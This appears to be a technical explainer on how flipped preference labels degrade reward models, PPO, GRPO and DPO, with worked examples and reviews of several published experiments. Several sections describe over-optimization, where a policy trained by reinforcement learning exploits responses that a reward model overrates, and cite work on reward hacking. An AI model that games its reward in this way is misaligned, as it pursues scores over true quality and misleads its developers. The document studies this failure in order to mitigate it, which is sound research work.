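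## How reinforcement learning passes on the reward model's errors

Even if a reward model and a DPO policy rank new pairs equally well, their errors affect the responses users see in different ways. DPO trains the policy only on the labeled pairs, whereas PPO optimizes the policy against the scores of a reward model trained on those pairs. During PPO, which responses the reward model overrates matters more than how many pairs it ranks wrongly.

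### When all rewards shrink together

Flipped labels shrink small margins by a factor of about $c = 1-2\eta$. To see what this does to the policy, suppose that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that the reward model multiplies each of them by $c$. For the ideal policy,

$$\text{gain in true reward} = \frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}, \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{c^2 s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

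With $s=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, clean labels give a gain of 2 and a KL divergence of 2. At a flip rate of 30 percent, $c$ is 0.4, so the gain falls to 0.8 and the KL divergence to 0.32, which means the policy stays closer to the reference policy. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 would restore the clean-label policy exactly. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before PPO also removes the factor $c$, and developers can do this without knowing the flip rate.

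Shrinking also preserves the order of the responses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) identifies a correct order as a sufficient condition for policy improvement. The policy moves probability from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones, which are the better responses if the order is correct. So shrinking alone cannot make the ideal policy worse than the reference.

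### When errors differ between responses

A real reward model's errors also vary from one response to the next, because labels are limited and annotators' mistakes cluster in certain kinds of pairs. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), when a kind of example is often mislabeled, the wrong signal dominates training on it and the model overfits the corrupted labels.

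Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good answers to the egg question, and the reward model scores each one with an independent normal error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score is the one with the largest error, so its score is too high by about 1.8 points on average, even though the answer is no better than the other 15.

If the true rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is about 2.5 above the average, and half of that difference is true reward. Selection is then inefficient but still useful. It becomes harmful when the reward model is less reliable on bad responses than on good ones, which can happen if the preference pairs hardly cover the bad ones. Suppose eight of the 16 answers recommend boiling the egg, with a true reward of 2.0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other eight recommend using the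 microwave, with a true reward of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 2.

| How we choose the answer | Average score | Average true reward | Share of microwave answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Higher score of one boiling and one microwave answer | 2.3 | 1.65 | 23% |
| Highest score of all 16 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 68% |

Mild selection improves the answers, but strong selection makes them worse than randomly chosen ones while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. The reward model ranks 77 percent of these mixed pairs correctly throughout, so measuring its pairwise accuracy would not reveal the decline.

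PPO raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, rather than just picking one answer. An error tied to microwaves in general affects many samples, so PPO keeps reinforcing it, while an error tied to one exact wording does little damage because the policy may never write that wording again.

### Early evidence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the problem measurable by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and optimized a policy against the proxy. As the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and later fell.

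In 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues linked unstable PPO training to wrong labels. They ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without a KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated. With three reward models trained after reversing or softening suspicious labels, it rose steadily. The researchers trained a fourth variant to score clearer pairs further apart but left the labels unchanged. With that variant, the KL divergence rose sharply, as it had with the ordinary model, which makes the labels a more likely cause of the instability than the form of the loss.

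GPT-4 still judged the answers from all four variants, even the one that trained unstably, clearly better than the ordinary version's on prompts that invite harmful answers. The improvement was smaller on ordinary requests for help.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, examined which reward model scores are reliable enough for PPO to train on. They sampled ten programs for each of the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, where automatic tests show whether a program works. The reward model was more reliable at high and low scores than at middling ones, so they changed PPO to train on a filtered set of samples, for instance only the best- and worst-scoring response to each prompt. With this filter, the rewards explained 95.2% of the variation in actual quality, up from 88.6%, when responses with similar rewards were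 grouped and averaged. Keeping only the best response lowered the figure to 45.4%, perhaps because there is little variation left to explain when every score is high.

PPO apparently found few overrated responses to exploit in this task, since the figure for unfiltered responses was still 0.876 at the end of reinforcement learning. The responses were programs, which pass or fail their tests, and nobody had flipped any labels. A reward model trained on wrong labels for open-ended advice may have much worse errors among its top scores.

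Later work filtered the preference pairs instead of PPO's samples. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on the half of the HH-RLHF pairs that a model had fitted most consistently and another on the full dataset. PPO produced a better policy with the first reward model.

### PPO with 30 percent of the labels flipped

In a more controlled test in the same paper, Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped labels themselves. They trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models, based on Llama 3.2, on HH-RLHF, and flipped 30 percent of the labels at random for one of them. They then ran PPO against each, usually with a KL penalty of 0.05 and eight sampled responses per prompt. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project supplied the gold score.

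| | Clean reward model | Reward model with 30% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's win rate on helpfulness | 74.3% | 48.7% |
| Gold score during PPO | Kept rising | Fell late in training |
| Distance from the reference policy (KL) | Smaller | Larger |

The paper doesn't specify what the two policies' answers were compared with in this test. In its general set-up, GPT-4 judges a policy's answers against the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, the training stage before preference learning. The two policies cannot have been compared with each other, because their win rates add up to more than 100 percent.

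A drop of almost 26 points in win rate is large compared with the effect of flips on the accuracy of similar reward models. In the paper's main experiments, held-out accuracy on HH-RLHF fell from 68.1 percent to 66.5 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent, and to 60.0 percent at 40 percent. At 30 percent, accuracy probably fell by between 2 and 8 points. Win rate and accuracy are different scales, and errors in the held-out labels make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is, but a developer who saw only the accuracy would hardly have expected the policy to get so much worse.

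"Clean" probably means only that the researchers didn't flip any labels themselves. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30 percent at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 40 percent, and the experiment would compare two sets of labels that both contain many errors. The paper also gives no error bars or number of repeated runs for this test, so the exact gap is uncertain.

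### Why the policy drifted further

Shrinking the rewards should by itself make the policy drift less, so it doesn't explain the larger drift. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the ideal policy's KL divergence should fall to about 16 percent of its clean value ($0.4^2$). If the researchers rescaled the rewards, which they don't report doing, the two policies should have drifted equally far.

Memorized labels can have large margins even when they are wrong, which could explain why the rewards did not shrink. Zhang, Jing and colleagues normally train reward models for two epochs, twice as long as Ouyang and colleagues did.

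Rescaling the scores could also have made the policy less cautious without removing the errors. Suppose that with clean labels, true differences between responses contribute a standard deviation of 1 to the scores and errors contribute 0.5, so true quality accounts for 80 percent of the variance. If flipped labels reduce the contribution of true differences to 0.4 and leave that of errors at 0.5, true quality accounts for only 39 percent. After rescaling, the policy moves as far as it would with clean labels, but mostly in response to errors.

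Neither effect by itself makes the drift larger than with clean labels. That happens only if the noisy reward model gives more reward for drifting. One plausible reason it might is that a policy that already answers most questions well can gain little more reward by improving, but it can keep gaining reward by giving an overrated kind of response more often, until it writes almost nothing else.

The gold score fell, so unless the gold model was misleading, the noisy reward model must have overrated some responses. Scores on a larger scale could explain the drift, because they would act like a smaller $\beta$, but they would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the noisy model had still ranked responses correctly, stronger optimization would have raised their true quality.

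### How much drift the labels can support

If the danger lies in moving too far, developers can limit the damage by stopping earlier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a given number of comparisons allows a policy to go. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of the responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

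$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ holds however good the reward model is. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the labels give no information about the rest. On average only $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, so the policy can at best find the top one among them. This is the same situation as in the example of the 16 answers, except that the differences between the responses are now real. The best of $N$ normal draws improves only with the square root of $\log N$, so ten times as many labels help very little.

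In practice, $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1 percent, the second term is 7.6. Moving further than that has no benefit and can increase the risk of over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper bound for labels with Bradley–Terry randomness, but not for labels that are also randomly flipped. As a rough substitute, we can count effective labels. A flip rate of 30 percent makes 100,000 labels worth about 16,000, which lowers the second term to 5.8 and the highest possible gain by 13 percent. Careful optimization should therefore lose little to flips, but a developer who keeps the old KL budget of 7.6 optimizes too far. If this estimate is roughly right, much of the decline that Zhang, Jing and colleagues observed was avoidable.

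The experiments support the form of the formula. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance and also fit well when the labels were noisy. However, the researchers optimized by choosing the best of several samples or by reweighting the reference policy, not by PPO. The formula could fit PPO results less well, because PPO changes the policy's weights and can make it produce responses that the reference policy almost never would.

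### Over-optimization in DPO

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Policies with a weak penalty for diverging from the reference model typically peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

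The curve has the same form that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning. The win rate follows $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other two methods, and the smallest model was the most prone.

The mechanism must differ, however. PPO repeatedly scores new responses with the reward model, so it can find responses that the reward model overrates. DPO never samples from its policy, so it cannot search for them. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which leaves too much undetermined, as in the earlier example of the policy that recommends the microwave nine times out of ten.

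That also makes the decline hard to notice from the training figures. The accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC, and a weak relation for IPO only because larger models did better on both. A developer has to generate text and judge it to find the peak.

These experiments don't show whether flipped labels make the peak come earlier, because the researchers didn't add any. Zhang, Jing and colleagues did train DPO on flipped labels and measured the final policies. On helpfulness, the win rate fell from 80 percent without added flips to 77 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent and 70 percent at 40 percent. On summaries of Reddit posts, it fell much faster, from 51 to 40 to 29 percent. The ten-point drop on helpfulness is smaller than PPO's 26-point drop at a lower flip rate, but the PPO result comes from a separate experiment that may have used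 a different opponent.

### What developers can do before PPO

With a separate reward model, developers can look for errors before training the policy by testing the model on pairs with trustworthy labels, and they can decide not to run PPO if it does badly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues show why the labels must be trustworthy. Their ordinary reward model's accuracy rose until about step 4,500 on the original held-out pairs, but fluctuated strongly on held-out pairs that GPT-4 had relabeled. They concluded that the model was learning the noise, which the original held-out labels shared.

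Such a test needs many pairs. On HH-RLHF, a flip rate of 20 percent lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. At an accuracy of about 68 percent, a test needs about 3,400 pairs for a drop of that size to equal two standard errors. Average accuracy can also miss the errors that matter, as in the microwave example. A better test would include high-scoring responses from a policy that PPO has trained for a while.

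Developers can run the same test on DPO's implicit reward. DPO has already changed the policy by then, but they can discard the new policy and return to the reference policy, so they lose only the training run. They can also judge the DPO policy's text directly, which is more informative than the implicit reward's accuracy. They can't test a reward model this way until they have optimized a policy against it.

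Averaging several reward models is another option, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) names ensembles as a practical way of estimating uncertainty to reduce over-optimization. If $k$ models have errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

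If four models with independent errors are averaged, the top score among 16 equally good answers exceeds the true score by 0.9 instead of 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is still 1.4. Models that train on the same flipped labels learn some of the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove those. Training each model on a different part of the data would make the errors less similar but leave every model with fewer labels.

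Disagreement within the ensemble can also be a sign that a score may be wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that their ten reward models disagreed most about pairs with very negative or very positive average margins. PPO could subtract part of the disagreement from the score, so that the policy gains less from responses that only some of the models rate highly. This again fails if all the models overrate the same response.

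Plain averaging has shown a modest benefit. In Zhang, Jing and colleagues' tests, averaging two independently trained models scored 68.8 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while a single model scored 66.5 percent. Neither result involved added label flips. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, say in their paper's title that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

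Having two models select each other's training data worked better. In collaborative reward modeling, the main method in *Two Minds Better Than One*, each model picks the pairs in a batch whose labels best match its own predictions, and the other model trains on them. This makes each model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. With 40 percent of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4 to 74.4 percent. Before PPO began, the researchers discarded the model that did worse on held-out data.

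DPO can use the same procedure with two policies in place of two reward models. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the two policies won 80 and 81 percent of the comparisons on helpfulness, against 70 percent for ordinary DPO. Averaging is harder to apply to DPO. An ensemble of reward models requires extra computation only during training, but averaging several DPO policies requires running all of them for every response or training another model to imitate the average.

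## Experiments that train both pipelines on flipped labels

In experiments by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, PPO lost 26 points of win rate with 30 percent of labels flipped and DPO lost ten points with 40 percent flipped, but their win rates may have been measured against different opponents. To learn which method is more sensitive to noise, researchers have to train both on the same flipped labels and judge the results in the same way.

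### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same base model and train on the same pairs, with the same labels flipped. The same evaluator should judge the same kind of output from both. If researchers test a reward model on held-out pairs but judge a DPO policy by its text, a ten-point drop may not be equally serious in the two tests.

Experiments need to measure each method's drop in performance from its own clean-label result. Two-stage RLHF often produces better policies than DPO even without flipped labels, so a lead over DPO on noisy labels doesn't necessarily show that it is more robust to noise.

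Researchers should also tune each method again at every flip rate. The best $\beta$ rises as labels become less informative, and training should stop earlier when there are more wrong labels to memorize. If researchers tune only on clean labels, they can't tell whether a method handles noise poorly or its settings no longer suit the data.

Finally, these experiments need several training runs per setting, because comparing the fall in win rate between the two pipelines depends on four measured win rates. With 1,000 test prompts and a win rate of about 70 percent, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two falls has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Testing every model on the same prompts reduces this error, but results also vary with the random seed used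 in training.

All this takes a lot of compute. Testing two methods at four flip rates with five seeds takes 40 training runs, and trying six settings for each method at each rate takes another 48. Published experiments skip some of these steps, which affects what we can conclude from their results.

### Llama 2 at flip rates of 10 to 40 percent

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), trained Llama-2-7B on Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They kept only single-turn conversations, which left 12,066 training pairs and 654 test pairs. They then randomly flipped between 10 and 40 percent of the training labels.

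For both DPO and PPO, the PerpCorrect paper compares the plain method with label smoothing (cDPO and cPPO), the correction of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (rDPO and rPPO), and PerpCorrect itself, which repairs the labels before training. PerpCorrect trains a helper model on about 50 pairs with trustworthy labels and uses it to compute the perplexity of both responses in every training pair. If the response marked as preferred is much less probable under the helper model than the other response, the label is probably wrong and PerpCorrect reverses it. It then adds the clearest cases to the helper model's training data and repeats the procedure.

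The table gives the average "reward accuracy" in percent. Since the paper has no results without flipped labels, the last column shows how much accuracy falls as the flip rate rises from 10 to 40 percent.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| cDPO | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 | 30.4 |
| rDPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
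| PerpCorrect-DPO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 2.6 |
| Plain PPO | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 10.4 |
| cPPO | 96.2 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 88.0 | 8.2 |
| rPPO | 95.9 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 5.3 |
| PerpCorrect-PPO | 96.4 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 3.2 |

Plain DPO fell by 39 points and plain PPO by 10. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this gap, because the standard deviation at 40 percent flips was 2.6 points for DPO and 0.8 for PPO.

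DPO's accuracy probably fell further than the results show, because they don't include clean labels. DPO reached 97.5 percent when PerpCorrect repaired the labels at the lowest flip rate, and its accuracy on clean labels is unlikely to be much lower. With 97.5 percent as the baseline, plain DPO lost about 44 points when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. The same estimate for PPO still gives a fall of about ten points.

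### What "reward accuracy" measures

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be that two-stage RLHF is less sensitive to noise, because the PPO rows don't measure the policy that PPO trained. Kong and colleagues define reward accuracy for PPO as the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. This is the reward model's clean accuracy, which running PPO doesn't affect.

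For DPO, they describe reward accuracy as how often the policy's own responses beat the preferred responses in the test set. Taken literally, this measures text quality, so we can't compare it with a reward model's accuracy.

The literal description is hard to reconcile with the results, though. Comparing texts requires a judge, and the paper doesn't name one. It would also be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on one consumer graphics card, beat the preferred responses 97 percent of the time. And if the labels became useless, the policy's text should become about as good as the reference policy's, but there is no reason to expect such text to win half the time. The accuracy of a score that ranks pairs, however, would approach 50 percent. The figures for DPO are therefore more likely to be the clean accuracy of its implicit reward.

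If so, the table compares an explicit and an implicit reward on the same held-out pairs, and the explicit one lost far less accuracy. This supports the view that reward models tolerate flipped labels better, but it doesn't show that PPO's responses would have been better than DPO's. PPO can exploit the errors that remain in a reward model, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of the text the model writes.

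If the literal description is correct after all, only comparisons within each method are reliable. Those comparisons still show that rDPO and PerpCorrect greatly reduced the drop in DPO's performance.

### Why plain DPO fell so far

Plain DPO's accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in its training data. It scored 92.5 percent when 90 percent of the labels were correct, 82.6 when 80 percent were, 68.5 at 70 percent and 53.2 at 60 percent. A model would produce roughly this pattern if it memorized every label and then ranked each new pair in the same way as the most similar training pair. (Flipped test labels would also produce it, but then rDPO couldn't have reached 90 percent.)

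Flips do not change an ideal model's ranking, so the drop in accuracy must have another cause. The flipped labels contained enough information for a DPO policy to rank most pairs correctly, since rDPO trained on the same labels and still reached 90 percent. It did so even though DPO may need more labels than a reward model does, and 12,066 pairs with 40 percent of the labels flipped are worth only about 480 clean ones.

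Plain DPO therefore seems to have used the labels badly, and the correction may have helped by making their weights more equal. At a flip rate of 40 percent, rDPO adds 2 to every label's weight, so each weight lies between 2 and 3. A label that strongly contradicts the model then has at most 1.5 times the weight of one the model has already fitted, whereas in plain DPO it can easily have 20 times the weight. Nearly equal weights keep training closer to the simple averaging that protects the ranking in Im and Li's theory.

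Infinite margins explain little of the fall in accuracy, because IPO and SLiC, which both limit the margin, lost almost as much as DPO. In tests by Kong and colleagues, raising the flip rate from 10 to 40 percent cut IPO's accuracy from 98.1 to 61.6 percent and SLiC's from 96.7 to 58.6 percent. If reward models were safer because their margins stay finite, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, IPO should have been safer too, since its target margin is fixed.

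The training settings may explain more. Kong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every method and don't report adjusting it to the flip rate. A learning rate that suits a reward model can be too high for DPO, and the policy would then memorize wrong labels sooner. Other researchers choose the two learning rates separately. For their smaller models, Wang and colleagues used half the reward model's learning rate for DPO.

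The ranking of the methods also depends on the data. Kong and colleagues repeated the DPO experiments with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Plain DPO ranked 66.9 percent of pairs correctly at a flip rate of 10 percent and 52.4 percent at 40 percent. rDPO, which had nearly restored DPO's accuracy on Golden HH, did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate and ranked only 45.2 percent of pairs correctly at the highest rate.

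The small majority left after flipping may help explain this result. If about 70 in 100 people agree on a typical OpenAssistant pair, flipping 40 percent of the labels leaves a majority of 54 to 46. At this flip rate, rDPO also magnifies random errors fivefold, which matters more when the majority is so small. On Golden HH, where nearly every pair has a clear winner, the same flip rate leaves a majority of almost 60 to 40. The OpenAssistant experiment did not include a reward model, so it is unknown whether one would have performed better.

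### Text quality after training on the same labels

Wang and colleagues compared the quality of the text instead. They used two base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and two datasets, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries. On each dataset, they trained reward models and DPO policies with 0, 20 and 40 percent of the labels flipped.

GPT-5 judged both pipelines on 1,000 test prompts against the same baseline, a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For DPO, GPT-5 compared the policy's response with the baseline's. For the reward model, the baseline wrote 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared the one the reward model scored highest with the baseline's usual response.

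To check GPT-5's judgments, Wang and colleagues asked three people to compare responses to 100 prompts. The smaller model's DPO policy, trained with 40 percent of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, won 62.6 percent of the time according to the people and 62.0 percent according to GPT-5.

Choosing the best of 20 responses is mild optimization. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of about 2, and it can only select responses that the fine-tuned model might write. The test measures how much a reward model can improve the text when there is little opportunity to exploit its errors. A policy trained for a long time with PPO could do better or worse.

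The next table shows win rates averaged over the two models and two datasets. URM and UDPO are the corrected losses of Wang and colleagues, and rRM is the reward-model version of rDPO.

| Method | 0% added flips | 20% added flips | 40% added flips | Fall from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, best of 20 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 |
| rRM, best of 20 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 10.5 |
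| URM, best of 20 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 8.3 |
| Plain DPO | 76.7 | 69.6 | 59.6 | 17.1 |
| rDPO | 84.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 9.3 |
| UDPO | 86.3 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 9.5 |

Without added flips, plain DPO and the plain reward model did almost equally well on average, although DPO did better on HH-RLHF and the reward model did better on the summaries. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, DPO lost 17.1 points and the reward model lost 14.5, a difference of 2.6 points. The difference was 29 points in the experiment by Kong and colleagues.

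Even this small difference is uncertain. If the errors are independent, the random choice of 1,000 test prompts alone gives the averaged difference a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper gives no error bars for these results, so we can't include variation between training runs in this estimate.

The base model mattered more than the method. With Llama, the reward model lost 10.3 points on each dataset, while DPO lost 15.6 on HH-RLHF and 16.1 on the summaries. With Qwen, the reward model lost 19.5 and 18.0, and DPO lost 17.2 and 19.4. Switching from Llama to Qwen increased the reward model's drop by about eight to nine points, which made it larger than DPO's on HH-RLHF.

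Both methods trained for three epochs, which gave them time to memorize wrong labels and may partly explain why the gap was so much smaller than in the other experiment. However, three epochs may have been too many for DPO even without added flips. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO policies with a low $\beta$ peaked after a quarter of an epoch. If plain DPO was already past its peak with the original labels, its baseline performance was too low, and a better-tuned policy would have had more room to get worse as labels were flipped.

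As in the PPO experiment of Zhang, Jing and colleagues, the original labels contain mistakes, so neither fall is measured from a model trained on clean labels.

Flips that depend on the pair gave results similar to those from purely random flips. Wang and colleagues used the scores of a trained reward model to make flips more likely when two responses were close in quality, and repeated the HH-RLHF experiment with Qwen. At an average flip rate of 40 percent, the win rate was 46.0 percent for the plain reward model and 56.4 percent for plain DPO, each within about two points of the result with random flips. But DPO's win rate fell more than the reward model's, by 19.0 points compared with 17.4, whereas the reward model's had fallen more under random flips. Since such a small change reversed the order, the order is weak evidence of which method is more robust to noise.

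Neither paper compares the two methods when someone deliberately chooses which labels to flip. Under the theory of Zhou and colleagues, both methods have the same error in the learned weights for such flips.

### Does the same correction help both equally?

With the corrected losses of Wang and colleagues, the reward model and DPO were about equally sensitive to noise. As added flips rose from 0 to 40 percent, the reward model trained with URM fell 8.3 points and the policy trained with UDPO fell 9.5. These drops were 6.2 and 7.6 points smaller, respectively, than without the correction.

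With 40 percent of the labels flipped, more than half of UDPO's advantage over plain DPO doesn't depend on the flips that the researchers added. UDPO was 17 points ahead at that flip rate, but it was already 9.6 points ahead without any added flips. URM's lead over the plain reward model was smaller, at 8.5 points with 40 percent of the labels flipped and 2.3 points without any added flips.

Part of that advantage could come from wrong labels already in the data, or from better training in general, since UDPO reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model, whether they are right or wrong. IPO, which doesn't model flips, also beat plain DPO without added flips, by 4.8 points on average. Its fall of about 12 points was smaller than that of plain DPO or the plain reward model, so a fixed target margin was more useful here than on Golden HH.

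Label smoothing hardly helped. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, it improved the reward model's average win rate by 1.7 points and DPO's by 0.1. This fits the theory that smoothing does not undo the flips' effect on the ideal solution. But in Kong and colleagues' experiment, smoothing raised DPO's accuracy by 12 points at the same flip rate. The two results are compatible if smoothing helps mainly by reducing memorization and DPO without smoothing memorized more in Kong and colleagues' experiment.

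Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of each correction at every flip rate. Plain DPO and the plain reward model have no such setting, so the corrected methods had more chances at a good result. They didn't retune the learning rate, the number of epochs or $\beta$ at each flip rate, though they could have tuned these settings for the plain methods.

In a further test with larger models, neither the reward model nor DPO consistently benefited more from the correction. Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, without flipping any labels. With Llama, the correction raised the win rate by 3.6 points for the reward model and 8.9 points for DPO. With Qwen, the gains were 10.3 and 4.3 points, respectively.

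### After reinforcement learning

The best-of-20 test still leaves out reinforcement learning, where a reward model's errors can do the most damage. Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that includes it, using Qwen-3-1.7B on HH-RLHF. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that needs no critic. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group average.

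| Method | 0% added flips | 20% added flips | 40% added flips | Fall from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, best of 20 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 19.5 |
| Plain reward model, GRPO | 55.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 6.5 |
| URM, GRPO | 60.3 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 3.8 |
| Plain DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 17.2 |
| UDPO | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 10.4 |

With 40 percent of the labels flipped, DPO still produced a better policy than GRPO, although the noise reduced its win rate more. DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned model fell by 17.2 points, from about 25 points above an even result to about eight. GRPO's fell by only 6.5 points, but its policy had hardly improved on the fine-tuned model to begin with, and after the fall it won less than half of the comparisons.

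GRPO's win rate probably fell so little because GRPO didn't optimize the policy very hard. Wang and colleagues sampled only two responses per prompt, and in GRPO's usual form the policy then learns only which of the two has the higher score. With the original labels, choosing the best of 20 responses gave a win rate of 63.4 percent, so the reward model could have improved the text more than GRPO did. The win rate from choosing the best of 20 also fell more than GRPO's when labels were flipped.

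A longer or better-tuned GRPO run might have started higher and then fallen further, as the PPO policy of Zhang, Jing and colleagues did. A fair test would have to tune reinforcement learning until it works well on clean labels before adding flips.

Shrunken margins shouldn't matter in this set-up. If GRPO divides the score differences within a group by their standard deviation, two responses always get the same pair of values, one positive and one negative, however close their scores are. Flipped labels can then affect the policy only by changing which response scores higher. The correction still raised GRPO's win rate by eight points at the highest flip rate, so URM must have improved the reward model's ranking, not just restored its margins.

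### How fast DPO declines as flips increase

Experiments without a reward model can't show which method is more sensitive to flipped labels, but they show whether DPO's decline in the two comparisons is typical. In both comparisons, the decline became steeper as flips increased. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO lost 10 points between flip rates of 10 and 20 percent, 14 in the next step and 15 in the last. In Wang and colleagues' averages, it lost 7 points over the first 20 percentage points of added flips and 10 over the next 20. Gao, Alon and Metzler had found a similar curve in 2024 with a much smaller model.

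Wang and colleagues' reward models lost 4 points as the flip rate rose from 0 to 20 percent and another 10 as it rose from 20 to 40 percent. DPO declined equally fast between 20 and 40 percent, so the two methods' rates of decline differed only at lower flip rates.

The size of the fall depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped. They measured a win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 mini, and the share of responses that the safety classifier MD-Judge classified as unsafe. CompassDPO is their own variant of DPO.

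| Result | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, win rate | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Plain DPO, unsafe responses | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| CompassDPO, win rate | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| CompassDPO, unsafe responses | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Flipping 30 percent of the labels removed about three quarters of plain DPO's reduction in unsafe responses. Before any safety training, 73.3 percent of the model's responses were unsafe. DPO lowered that share by 16 points without added flips and by only 4 points with them. Its win rate fell by only 2.4 points, but this is weak evidence that DPO tolerates noise, because the model already had a win rate of 40.2 percent before safety training.

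CompassDPO's win rate fell by 4.8 points, twice as much as plain DPO's, but it was still far higher at every flip rate. As with GRPO, the method with the smaller fall was the worse choice. Plain DPO had gained too little from training for its win rate to fall far.

The same paper provides evidence on why flipped labels harm DPO. Liu and colleagues trained plain DPO for three epochs and measured how much each pair contributed to the size of the updates. As training went on, the contributions became concentrated in a small share of the pairs, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell. This pattern would be expected if labels that contradict the model get the most weight.

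CompassDPO reduces these contributions in two ways. After the first 30 percent of training, it mixes in the loss for the opposite label on a few pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy. It also limits the influence of the pairs with the highest loss. The limit alone improved the results more than the mixing alone. Both parts use only the implicit reward, so DPO can gain some protection against flips without a separate reward model.

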